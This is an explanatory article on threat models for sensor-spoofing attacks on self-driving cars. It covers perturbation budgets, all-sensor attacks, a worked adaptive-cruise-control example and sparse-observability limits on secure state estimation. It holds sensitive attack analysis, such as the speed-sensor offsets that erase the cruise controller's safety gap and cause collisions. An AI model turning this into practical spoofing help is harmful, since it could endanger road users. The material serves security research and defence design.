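# Sensor-spoofing threat models for autonomous vehicles: bounded, all-sensor and persistent attacks

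## Background: sensor readings, driving decisions and the parts of a threat model

Sensor spoofing means producing false but believable sensor readings, either by manipulating the sensor or by altering the data it sends. Self-driving cars are vulnerable to it because they steer, brake and accelerate based on sensor readings and have no other way to perceive the road. An attacker who can alter those readings can change how a car drives without touching its brakes or software.

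The harm from a spoofing attack depends on which sensor readings the attacker can shift, how far and for how long. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. One threat model for a car might assume an attacker who can slightly change a single speed reading for a second or two, while another might assume one who can bias every reading on the car by 10% of its true value, continuously, until the car hits something. Researchers can use a threat model to work out what an all-sensor attack would do to a car before anyone has settled whether such an attack is practical.

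### What the sensors measure

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates the sensors that detect objects around a car from those that measure the car's own physical state. Cameras, LiDAR and radar are in the first group. Cameras record flat colour images, which are good for recognising traffic signs and lane markings but, as *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* points out, much worse for judging distance. LiDAR measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing the echoes, as *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* describes. An echo from an object 30 metres away takes about 200 nanoseconds to return, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Radar uses radio waves and works better in bad weather. It also measures speed directly, because motion towards or away from the radar changes the frequency of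 the echo (the Doppler effect).

A car finds its own position using GNSS, the general name for GPS and the other satellite positioning systems. The receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, to within 2 to 5 metres under open sky, or centimetres with correction services. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes how signals in cities bounce off buildings and travel further than they should, which adds errors of metres to tens of metres while the signals still pass the receiver's routine quality checks. A sensor can therefore give a false reading that appears normal even when there is no attack.

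An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation at a high rate. The car adds these measurements up to track its motion, and the errors add up too. After ten seconds, a constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² becomes a speed error of 1 m/s and a position error of 5 metres. Wheel-speed sensors measure how fast the wheels turn, and the car multiplies that rate by the tyre's radius to get its speed. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* lists tyre radius and slip among the weaknesses of this method. A tyre 2% smaller than the software assumes makes the speed reading about 2% too high at any speed. Some threat models let an attacker introduce the same kind of percentage bias deliberately.

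Every sensor has its own weaknesses, so cars combine several, a practice called sensor fusion. The sixth-generation system of the robotaxi company Waymo (2024) has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with that system in February. An attacker who wants to falsify everything such a car senses has to deal with all of these sensors.

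### From readings to driving

Xu, Han and colleagues' 2022 survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), describes a vehicle by its sensor data, the states it estimates from those data, and its control outputs. The states include the vehicle's own speed and position and the obstacles, lanes and pedestrians around it.

Perception turns raw data into objects, for example by identifying a cluster of LiDAR points as a car 40 metres ahead. State estimation combines readings that relate to the same quantity. *An End-to-End Learning-Based Multi-Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Localization* (2025) lists Kalman filters, particle filters and graph-based optimisation as the usual tools. A Kalman filter predicts the car's state from its previous state, then corrects the prediction towards the new readings, giving more weight to sensors with less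 expected noise. Engineers commonly measure that noise beforehand. For the racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), they measured it in calibration runs and short test laps, with no attacker present. A basic filter therefore gives a spoofed reading the same weight as a genuine one from the same sensor, unless another check rejects it.

Planning then chooses a path and a speed, usually after the system predicts where nearby road users will go, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A car's driving policy is the rule or trained network that maps sensor readings to these actions. Xu and colleagues give an example of how an error passes through these stages. A spoofer creates LiDAR points where there is nothing, perception reports an obstacle, and the car brakes hard on a motorway with traffic behind it.

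The actions also change what the sensors measure next. If a car brakes, the distance to the car ahead grows, and the new distance affects the next decision. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. It can correct a small error, since the next reading reflects the result of the last action, but it can also carry an error from one sensor to another. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which false IMU data trigger unnecessary motion compensation in a camera, which blurs the image and causes the vehicle to misclassify an object that the attacker did not alter.

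Some vehicles replace the separate stages with a single network that maps sensor data directly to control commands. Xu and colleagues leave out these single-network designs, and so does *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of how sensor attacks spread through a vehicle. Their accounts of how errors propagate therefore apply to the staged design.

### Spoofing, jamming and attacks on the actuators

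Jamming targets the same sensors as spoofing but has a cruder effect. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, defines it as a denial of service in which the attacker drowns the sensor in noise until no usable measurement remains. In computer security terms, jamming destroys availability and spoofing destroys integrity. The distinction goes back at least to *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, 2008), which called the two kinds denial-of-service and deception attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude jamming from their survey because it gives the attacker less control over what the vehicle does and is generally easy to detect. A car can slow down or rely on its other sensors when a camera is dazzled, because the fault is evident, but a distance reading that is 8% too long is not evidently wrong.

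An actuator attack alters the controller's commands instead of the sensor readings. For example, the controller may request hard braking while the brakes receive a request for gentle braking. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives sensor and actuator attacks separate terms in its equations and, like much of the literature, assumes that an attacker controls only one or the other. This assumption matters because an attacker who controls both and knows the system fully can remove every trace of the actuator attack from the readings, which makes the attack provably undetectable.

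Researchers disagree somewhat about which attack routes count as spoofing. In the standard model, as Xu and colleagues state it, the attacker has access to the vehicle's surroundings and sensor data but not to its software or settings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) also lets the attacker intercept and alter messages sent to the car by roadside beacons. The route makes no difference to the mathematics, because the equations contain only the value the car receives.

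### Received reading = true reading + perturbation

Write y for the true reading, δ for the perturbation and ỹ for the reading the car receives. Then

ỹ = y + δ

The "true" reading here is the one the sensor would have given at that moment without the attack, including ordinary noise. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, its wheel sensor would have given 30.2 m/s because of noise, and an attacker lowers the reading to 27.2 m/s. The perturbation is −3 m/s because it is measured from 30.2, not from the car's actual speed.

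The words "at that moment" also matter, because in a closed loop an attack changes how the car moves. The reading is compared with an unspoofed measurement of where the car is now, not of where it would have been without the attack. If an attack has already drawn a car five metres closer to the vehicle in front, the shorter distance is the true reading.

Papers across the field use the same equation with different symbols. The equation alone does not restrict the attack, because any false reading equals the true one plus some difference δ. Cárdenas and colleagues even write denial of service this way, with a perturbation that exactly cancels the signal and leaves zero. A threat model therefore restricts the attack only through the limits it sets on δ.

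The notation does not specify where in the pipeline the perturbation enters. It could alter raw sensor data, such as the brightness of pixels or the timing of laser echoes. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds it after perception has finished. The attacker perturbs the twenty quantities that the simulated car receives, which are its own speed and heading, plus the relative distance, direction and velocity of each of the six nearest vehicles. In this setup, "the attacker shifts the distance by 5%" means that some unspecified physical trick makes the perception software produce a distance 5% off. This is convenient for studying driving policies, but it ignores how hard the trick would be to find.

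### The five parts of a threat model

General frameworks for describing attackers already exist. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes an attacker by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what data they can alter. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For spoofing attacks on cars, it is useful to split capabilities into how much the attacker can change sensor readings, which sensors they can affect and how long they can keep doing so. Together with the attacker's knowledge and goal, these give the threat model five parts.

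The size limit, or perturbation budget, is the largest perturbation the attacker may apply at any one moment. Fan and colleagues use a single number ε and require |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each observed quantity i. This is a bound on the infinity norm of δ, which is its largest entry in absolute value. It allows the attacker to perturb every quantity by the full ε at the same time, whereas a limit on the sum of the perturbations would force the attacker to choose between them.

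The set of compromised sensors determines which readings the attacker can alter. Anand and colleagues represent it by multiplying the perturbation by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each compromised channel and a 0 for each safe one. If every diagonal entry is 1, all sensors are compromised. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) allows for this case, since its attacker can manipulate any number of sensors during a mission. In the 2018 reinforcement-learning paper, the attacker can also inject data into any sensor, but different types of sensors are not equally vulnerable.

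Duration is the set of time steps at which δ may differ from zero. A persistent attack continues at every step once it has begun, and an intermittent one switches on and off. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) limits the number of interventions, so the attacker has to save them for critical moments. Part of the justification is that real perturbations are infrequent. This attack-count budget does not limit the size of each intervention.

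An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker fully knows the system, to black-box, where the attacker can at most observe its behaviour from outside. Xiao and colleagues apply these terms to the sensor alone, so an attack on an IMU is white-box if the attacker must know the chip's resonant frequency. In work on driving policies, the terms usually refer to the policy. Anand and colleagues assume full knowledge of the plant, the controller and even the alarm threshold. They defend this as a useful worst case but grant that real attackers may know much less. Knowledge is also separate from skill, since an attacker may know exactly which perturbation would do the most damage but be unable to produce it. Zhang and colleagues track this gap as "precision", which the additive model normally assumes is perfect.

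The last part of a threat model is the attacker's goal. An attacker may want a car to stop, take a wrong turn or crash, and the best perturbation differs for each. Fan and colleagues make the goal explicit by giving their simulated attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else.

Combining the settings that most favor the attacker in each part of the threat model gives an attacker who knows the whole system and applies a bounded bias to every sensor at every step to cause a collision. The bias δᵢ(t) satisfies |δᵢ(t)| ≤ bᵢ(t) for all readings i and all times t after the attack begins, where b is the budget. With a 10% budget, bᵢ(t) is a tenth of the size of the true reading. Fan and colleagues simulate a similar attack, which can perturb all twenty quantities over many steps and uses the policy's gradients to choose the perturbations.

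An attacker who can alter every sensor reading at every time step can do anything a weaker attacker can do within the same size limit, including leaving most sensors alone or waiting for the right moment. A defence proven to withstand this attacker therefore withstands all the weaker ones under that limit. But a crash under the all-sensor attack does not show whether the car would also crash if the attacker controlled only the radar.

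### An adaptive cruise controller

Tiwari, in *Attacking a Feedback Controller* (2015), studies spoofing on a system small enough to work through by hand. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a suitable distance behind the one in front. The model has two cars on a straight road, with v and a for the speed and acceleration of the follower and v_lead for the speed of the leader. The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, the follower's speed changes at the rate a, and a changes at the rate u, which the controller sets:

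u = −3a − 3(v − v_lead) + gap − (v + 10)

u is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³. The term −3a damps any acceleration or braking already under way. The next term slows the follower when it is faster than the leader. The rest speeds the follower up when the gap is wider than the desired v + 10 metres and slows it down when the gap is narrower.

Now let both cars travel at the same steady speed. Then a = 0 and v = v_lead, and since the acceleration is not changing, u = 0 as well. The equation reduces to 0 = gap − (v + 10), or

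gap = v + 10

The gap between the cars is one second of travel plus 10 metres, so they are 20 metres apart at 10 m/s and 40 metres apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

When the leader drives at constant speed, the gap returns to this value after a disturbance. The error in the gap follows a linear equation with characteristic polynomial s³ + 3s² + 4s + 1, whose three roots all have negative real parts, so the error decays to zero. The slowest-decaying component has a root of about −0.32, so once the faster components have faded, the remaining error shrinks by roughly 27% a second.

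The controller uses four readings: the follower's acceleration and speed, the leader's speed, and the gap. On a real car, these would come from an IMU, wheel-speed sensors and a radar or LiDAR, and each reading can have its own δ. The follower's speed enters the formula twice, in the comparison with the leader's speed and in the desired gap, so an error in that reading affects both terms.

Tiwari defines safety as gap ≥ 0 and lets the leader accelerate at anything between −5 and 2 m/s². The equations put no limit on how hard the follower can brake and include no delay, which makes this controller more capable than a real one. It does not engage in every situation, however. Both speeds must lie between 0 and 30 m/s, the gap must be at least 5 metres, and it must also satisfy

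gap ≥ 10 + (v − v_lead) + 0.1(v² − v_lead²)

When a follower is travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, the controller will take over only if the gap between them is at least 70 metres. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, a gap of 10 metres is enough, even though this is 30 metres short of the controller's target gap.

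## The size limit: absolute, percentage and normalised perturbation budgets

A limit of 10% and a limit of 3 m/s allow the same false speed readings when a car is travelling at 30 m/s. In a traffic jam at 2 m/s, the 10% limit allows an error of only 0.2 m/s, while the 3 m/s limit allows an error larger than the car's speed. Two papers that both assume a "small" perturbation can therefore describe attackers with very different capabilities.

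### Three ways to write the limit

An absolute budget gives each sensor a fixed limit in its own units, such as 1 m/s for a speed or 2 metres for a distance. With bᵢ(t) again standing for the budget of reading i at time t, and Bᵢ for a constant,

bᵢ(t) = Bᵢ

A percentage budget is a fixed share pᵢ of the true reading, so it grows and shrinks as the reading does:

bᵢ(t) = pᵢ |yᵢ(t)|

The normalised budget comes from machine learning. Engineers usually rescale the inputs of a neural network to similar sizes, for instance by dividing each one by its largest expected value. If sᵢ is the divisor for reading i, a single limit ε on all the rescaled inputs allows a perturbation in the original units of

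bᵢ(t) = ε sᵢ

A normalised budget is a form of absolute budget. An ε of 0.05 allows a change of up to 5% of the scale, regardless of the current reading. The table compares the three forms for four readings, using illustrative absolute limits and scales.

| True reading | Absolute budget | 10% budget | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 30 m/s | ±1 m/s | ±3 m/s | ±1.5 m/s (scale 30 m/s) |
| Distance, 40 m | ±2 m | ±4 m | ±10 m (scale 200 m) |
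| Heading relative to the lane, 5° | ±2° | ±0.5° | ±9° (scale 180°) |
| Pixel brightness, 100 | ±8 | ±10 | ±12.75 (scale 255) |

If the vehicle ahead is 5 metres away instead of 40, the percentage limit drops to half a metre, but ε = 0.05 still lets the attacker change the measured distance by 10 metres.

A single ε makes sense for images because every pixel has the same scale. *UniAda* (2026), which attacks networks that steer directly from camera images, gives an example in which a perturbation with ε = 15 changes an image classifier's label from Labrador to Saluki. If ε is a limit per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 6% of the range. On a driving network, a perturbation too faint to see changed the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

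Speeds, distances and angles have no common scale. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore replaces the single ε with a separate limit for each input. A limit of zero means that the attacker cannot change that input.

Fan and colleagues use a single ε of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 for the speeds, headings and distances that their simulated car receives. The physical size of the perturbation depends on how each quantity is scaled. Applied to raw values, an ε of 0.05 allows changes of 5 centimetres in distance, 0.05 m/s in speed, and either 0.05° or 2.9° in heading, depending on whether the software uses degrees or radians. With the scales in the table, it allows changes of 10 metres, 1.5 m/s and 9°. The changes to raw values are barely distinguishable from sensor noise, whereas the scaled budget lets an attacker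 hide most of a braking distance in town.

Limits in physical units avoid this problem. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lets the attacker shift the observed track of a neighbouring car by up to 0.5 metres over three seconds. A reader can judge at once whether half a metre is a plausible error for a tracked car. In one case, the attack raised the average sideways error in the predicted path from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The prediction then looked like a lane change, and the planning logic called for braking at 12 m/s², harder than the software's limit for normal driving.

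The form of the budget also affects what a defender can infer. If an absolute budget allows a change of up to 3 m/s and the car receives 27 m/s, the true speed lies between 24 and 30 m/s. Everett and colleagues rely on this symmetry when they treat the true state as lying within ε of the received one. A percentage budget lacks this symmetry because the percentage is taken of the true speed. Under a 10% budget, a received 27 m/s could come from any true speed between 27/1.1 and 27/0.9, or about 24.5 to 30 m/s. A defender who takes 10% either side of the received value gets 24.3 to 29.7 m/s, and so wrongly rules out a true speed of 30 m/s.

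### Limits on many readings at once

When a threat model covers several readings, it also needs a rule for combining their perturbations. Everett and colleagues divide each perturbation by its own limit and then require the norm of the result, a measure of its overall size, to be at most 1. With the infinity norm, also written l∞, the rule is

max |δᵢ/bᵢ| ≤ 1

With the l2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, it is

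√(Σ (δᵢ/bᵢ)²) ≤ 1

and the attacker has to share out the error instead of pushing every reading to its limit. For two readings, the permitted perturbations form a rectangle under l∞ and an ellipse inside that rectangle under l2.

The difference between l∞ and l2 limits grows with the number of readings. With twenty normalised inputs and an l∞ limit of 0.05, the attacker can shift every input by 0.05, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. Under an l2 limit of 0.05, an attacker who spreads the error evenly can shift each input by only about 0.011.

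This affects how to interpret some robustness tests. Fan and colleagues limit their trained adversary with l∞, but for a separate test of random noise they draw perturbations from a sphere of radius 0.05. Both tests are labelled ε = 0.05, but with twenty inputs the noise moves a typical input only about a fifth as far as the adversary can. The noise is easier to withstand because it is both undirected and smaller.

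The l∞ norm is the more natural choice for an attacker who falsifies every sensor, because spoofing a radar by its full limit does not weaken the spoofing of a wheel sensor unless both attacks share a transmitter or power supply.

### Reasons for having a limit

One justification for a size limit is physical, since spoofing equipment has limited power and range, and sensors have limits on what they can report. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* takes its bias values from each sensor's specifications. Its simulated attacker shifts GPS positions by between 5 and 50 metres, which the paper gives as the operating limit of the GPS sensor. A specification is a sensible starting point, but it describes the sensor, so experiments are needed to establish what a particular spoofer can achieve.

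The more common justification for limiting perturbation size is to avoid detection. In their survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) observe that attackers often keep perturbations within a norm bound to make them harder to detect. *Less is More* (2024), which attacks driving policies at a few chosen moments, sets a perturbation threshold for the same reason. Tiwari splits the attack into a stealthy phase, with offsets too small to tell from noise, and an open phase with larger ones.

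This argument is weaker for numerical readings than for images. In image research, "small" usually means that a person would not see the change. Nobody looks at the wheel-speed signal of a moving car, so detection depends on whatever monitoring software the car has, and a limit chosen without reference to that software may be far too strict or too generous. Some papers do derive the budget from an alarm threshold. A monitor can also use more than the size of each individual error. Suppose a speed sensor has independent random noise of 0.2 m/s. A constant bias of 0.2 m/s is unremarkable in one reading, but averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.02 m/s, a tenth of the bias. Averaging helps only if the monitor has an independent estimate of the speed for comparison.

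A limit also makes the worst case computable. If an attacker can report anything at all, the question of what the worst false reading would do has a useless answer, because the attacker can choose whichever reading produces the worst action. Once the perturbation has a limit, the question becomes an optimisation problem. For an output that depends linearly on the readings, with coefficients kᵢ, the largest change an l∞ attacker can cause is

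Σ |kᵢ| bᵢ

because the attacker pushes each reading to its limit in the harmful direction. In the cruise controller described earlier, the car's own speed has a total coefficient of −4, so an attacker who can shift that reading by 1 m/s can change the control output by at most 4 m/s³.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) applies nearly the same formula to neural networks, which are not linear. The method requires a range of possible inputs, set by ε, which it carries through the network layer by layer. Where a unit of the network could respond in either of two ways within that range, the method encloses its response between two straight lines. This gives a linear expression that never exceeds the network's estimate of how good an action is within that range, and the formula gives the expression's lowest value directly.

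These justifications lead to different limits. A limit based on sensor physics can allow errors of tens of metres, while one based on avoiding detection may allow only centimetres. Computability does not determine a particular limit, since the calculation can start from any ε, although the guarantee generally becomes looser as ε grows.

### Where the numbers come from

Papers tend to justify having a limit more carefully than they justify its value. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, impose an l∞ bound of ε to keep perturbations small and describe ε as "a small positive value". They enforce the bound by passing the attacking network's output through tanh, which always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying by ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* gives each sensor its own limit,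 between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, without explaining those figures.

Fan and colleagues say they chose their parameters using prior studies and extensive tuning, aiming for the best performance. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, which has several of the same authors, also refers to prior literature and tuning for its key settings, including ε values of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Although tuning is a normal way to choose a learning rate, it is a poor way to choose an attacker's strength, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the value that made the experiment work well. Borrowing a value from earlier work makes results easier to compare, but the earlier value needs a justification too.

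The choice of budget can change whether a defence looks adequate. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a simulated car must make a left turn across traffic. With the paper's own defence, it crashed in 3.67% of test drives at ε = 0.03 and 4.40% at 0.05, but in 38.67% at 0.07. A reader who saw only the two smaller budgets would think the problem was nearly solved. Judging whether the defence is good enough for a real car requires knowing which of the three values a real spoofer can reach, and the experiment was not designed to answer that.

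Percentage budgets for sensor readings are uncommon in this literature. *Less is More* cites an attack that perturbs the car's actions, rather than its sensor readings, by up to 20%. The nearest equivalent for readings is the multiplicative attack in *An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles* (2024), which covers adaptive cruise control (ACC). That paper mostly models attacks that add false data to the readings, as is usual, but it includes multiplication because the mathematical form of a real attack is unclear.

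### One false speed reading in the cruise controller

The cruise controller makes the difference between the budgets easy to see. Suppose an attacker can falsify only the follower's own speed sensor and adds a constant offset c to it. The controller then uses v + c wherever its formula calls for v:

u = −3a − 3(v + c − v_lead) + gap − (v + c + 10)

The offset contributes −3c in the comparison of speeds and −c in the desired gap, or −4c in total, which is the extra term in Tiwari's model. Solving for the steady gap as before gives

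gap = v + 10 + 4c

Every 1 m/s that the attacker subtracts from the speed reading shortens the gap by 4 metres. One metre is lost because the car keeps a shorter gap at lower measured speeds. The other three are lost because the car also measures its speed as lower than the leader's, so it closes in until the gap is short enough to offset the apparent speed difference.

With c = −2.5 m/s, the formula reduces to gap = v. This removes the 10-metre safety margin, so the two cars touch when they stop.

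Now let the attacker apply a percentage bias d instead, so that the sensor reports v(1 + d). The offset is then dv, and

gap = 10 + v(1 + 4d)

For d = −10%, the following distance is 10 + 0.6v metres, with v in m/s. At 30 m/s, the car follows at 28 metres instead of 40, which shortens the time gap between the two cars from 1.33 to 0.93 seconds. The attack has no effect on the distance at standstill.

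| Steady speed | Gap, no attack | Gap, offset of −2.5 m/s | Gap, bias of −10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 20 m | 22 m |
| 30 m/s | 40 m | 30 m | 28 m |

The offset removes 10 metres at every speed, so it matters most at low speed, where the gap was only 10 metres to begin with. The percentage bias matters most at motorway speeds. A bias of −25% would hold the gap at 10 metres at all speeds, and anything stronger would make the gap shrink as the cars speed up, but the bias would have to reach −33% before the steady gap fell to zero at 30 m/s, the controller's top speed. Testing this controller only in slow traffic would therefore make the absolute attack look alarming and the percentage attack look harmless.

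Unlike a constant offset, a percentage bias also changes how the car responds to disturbances. The characteristic polynomial given earlier becomes s³ + 3s² + 4(1 + d)s + 1. With d = −10%, its slowest root moves from about −0.32 to −0.39, so errors in the gap die away slightly faster. The car settles quickly at too short a distance, without any visible instability.

Both formulas describe steady driving, but a collision can happen before the cars settle. Tiwari used a model checker, software that searches a system's possible behaviours for an unsafe one, and let it vary the starting conditions and the leader's braking. With offsets of up to 2.1 m/s in either direction, it found no collision. At 2.2 m/s, it found one within six seconds. That threshold is a little below the steady formula's 2.5 m/s, as expected when the leader can brake. The safe result is slightly less certain, because the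 search checked the cars only every two seconds and over a limited time, so it could have missed a brief contact.

At standstill, an offset of −2.5 m/s produces a reading of −2.5 m/s, as if the car were reversing. If the software replaced negative speeds with zero, the stationary car would return to a gap of 10 metres. The smallest steady gap would then be 2.5 metres, at a speed of 2.5 m/s. Closing that gap completely would take an offset of about −3.3 m/s, so this very simple plausibility check would raise the budget the attacker needs by a third.

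Tiwari notes that attacking the gap sensor instead would give the same results with rescaled limits. This is because, in the formula, a gap reading 4 metres too long has the same effect as a speed reading 1 m/s too low, so the limit of 2.1 m/s becomes 8.4 metres. That is 21% of a 40-metre gap but 84% of a 10-metre one, so no single percentage of the gap corresponds to the 2.1 m/s limit.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to other controllers. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulates a different cruise controller, which passes its speed measurements through a Kalman filter. Sustained small biases made the car's measured speed climb, and the gap first widened, then shrank rapidly towards a collision. In Tiwari's controller, a constant overreading only widens the steady gap. The same kind of bias on the same sensor can therefore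 be dangerous or merely inconvenient, depending on the control software.

### Where percentages break down

A percentage budget suits errors that are themselves proportional, like those from a wrong tyre radius. Many spoofing attacks do not behave that way.

The most obvious problem with a percentage budget is that it allows no perturbation when the true reading is zero. The attacker therefore cannot make a stationary car ahead appear to move, or report a turn while the car is driving straight, even though mistaking a stopped vehicle for a moving one can cause crashes. Adding a small constant B, so that the budget becomes B + p|y|, fixes this. With B = 0.5 m/s and p = 5%, the worst steady gap in the cruise example is 8 + 0.8v, which is worse than normal at every speed, including standstill.

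No such repair works for objects that appear or vanish. The phantom obstacle that Xu and colleagues describe has no true distance, so a percentage error in its distance is undefined. If an empty road is represented as a distance of 200 metres, the edge of the sensor's range, then a phantom at 10 metres is a perturbation of −95%, and hiding a real car at 20 metres is one of +900%. Small percentage budgets exclude both attacks, as do small absolute budgets, so a car that is provably safe against 10% errors in distance might still brake hard for a phantom.

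Percentage budgets also depend on where the scale starts. Headings of 10° and 350° are only 20° apart, but a 10% budget allows an error of 1° in the first case and 35° in the second. The same budget would allow a 500-metre position error for a car 5 kilometres from the origin of its map. Moving the origin to the car's current position would reduce the permitted error to zero, even though the road and the attacker had not changed. An absolute budget is unaffected by a change of origin, but its limit must be converted if the units change. A percentage needs no conversion between m/s and km/h, but it does need a zero with physical meaning, which speeds and distances have and compass headings and map coordinates do not.

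The effect of a percentage error in speed also depends on which speed the car measures. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (2024) models a controller that acts on the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed between the two cars, which a radar can measure directly. If both cars are doing 30 m/s, their relative speed is zero, so a 10% error in it is also zero. If the car instead calculates relative speed from separate measurements of the two cars' speeds, 10% errors in opposite directions can make its own speed read 27 m/s and the leader's 33 m/s, so the leader seems to be pulling away at 6 m/s.

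The same thing happens in the cruise example, where a −10% bias in the follower's speed sensor alone shortened the gap at 30 m/s from 40 metres to 28. If the car has a radar that measures relative speed directly, the falsified speed sensor affects only the desired gap, and the steady gap is 10 + v(1 + d), or 37 metres. With the same control law, road and 10% budget, the attack now shortens the gap by 3 metres instead of 12.

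## The set of sensors: from one compromised sensor to all of them

The cruise-control attacks described so far falsify one reading and leave the others genuine. An attacker who controls more sensors can push the car towards a mistake with more false readings, and fewer genuine ones remain to contradict them. If the false readings can be wrong by any amount, the car can become unable to determine its true state once the attacker controls half of its sensors, and often well before that. If the error in each reading is limited, the car can still estimate its state to within some margin, even when every reading is false.

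### When false readings can take any value

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a simple way to describe attacks without a size limit. Their model of a self-driving car has two versions of each quantity, such as physical speed and sensed speed, and an equation that sets them equal. They model a compromised speed sensor by deleting the speed equation, which lets the sensed speed take any value. Deleting the equation for every sensor would leave the controller's inputs with no connection to the road.

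A car can tolerate some false readings if several sensors measure the same thing. Suppose it has five noise-free speed readings and an attacker falsifies two of them. The other three agree exactly, so the car can use the speed that most readings share. With only four readings, two of them false, the car might receive 30, 30, 27 and 27 m/s. Either it is doing 30 m/s and the attacker has lowered two readings, or it is doing 27 m/s and the attacker has raised the other two. Both explanations require two false readings, so no algorithm can determine the true speed from these numbers alone.

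Yang and Lv (2021), in *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving*, apply this argument to vehicles that send their measurements to a shared server. They prove that N readings of one quantity determine it if and only if fewer than N/2 are false. If two values can each explain the readings with fewer than N/2 of them false, then fewer than N readings are false under either value, and at least one is genuine under both. Both values must equal that reading, so they are the same.

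Most of a car's sensors measure different things, so counting votes is not enough. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over a period of time determine its complete state. If the state of a car on a straight road is its position and speed, a satellite receiver alone makes the car observable, because successive positions also give the speed, but a wheel-speed sensor alone does not, because its readings give the distance travelled without the starting position.

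Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that the exact state of a noise-free linear system can be recovered when up to s sensors give false readings if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

The number doubles for the same reason as in the speed example. Suppose two states fit the readings, each with its own set of at most s false sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. All the other sensors are genuine under either explanation, so both states must produce the same readings on them. If the system is still observable from those sensors alone, the two states are identical.

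Conversely, suppose that without some set of 2s sensors, the remaining sensors give the same readings in two different states, A and B. An attacker can split the 2s sensors into two groups of s. If one group reports what it would show in state A and the other what it would show in state B, the full set of readings fits both states. Either state would require only s false sensors, so the car cannot tell which one it is in.

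When s is half the number of sensors, removing 2s sensors leaves none, so exact recovery is impossible in any system. Many systems fail with fewer compromised sensors. A car with three satellite receivers and two wheel-speed sensors can tolerate only one false sensor, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one receiver, but removing four could remove all three. If an attacker shifts the positions reported by two receivers forward by 5 metres, the wheel-speed sensors cannot show which receivers are correct, because the car's speed would be the same at either position.

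The cruise controller is not even 1-sparse observable, because without its gap reading, the two speeds show how the gap changes but not how large it is. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares sparse observability to error-correcting codes, where detecting an error takes less redundancy than correcting it. Detecting every harmful attack on s sensors requires s-sparse observability, and correcting it requires 2s-sparse observability. The cruise controller can do neither with one gap sensor, because a constant error in the gap reading looks exactly like a different gap.

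*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey that still gives the 2s theorem as the basic limit, also covers constant sensor errors. If part of a system's state stays the same from one step to the next unless something acts on it, the readings alone cannot separate the state from such errors, even when the errors are known to be constant. For example, the gap between two cars stays the same while their speeds are equal, and a gap of 40 metres with an error of −5 metres gives the same reading as a gap of 35 metres with no error.

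The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* defends this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state, so an attacker who controls one will probably keep it.

Even when exact recovery is possible, it may take a lot of computation. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of sensors grows. Checking whether a system is sparse observable is also hard. But if at least 2s + 1 sensors can each observe every natural mode of the system's motion, recovery is fast.

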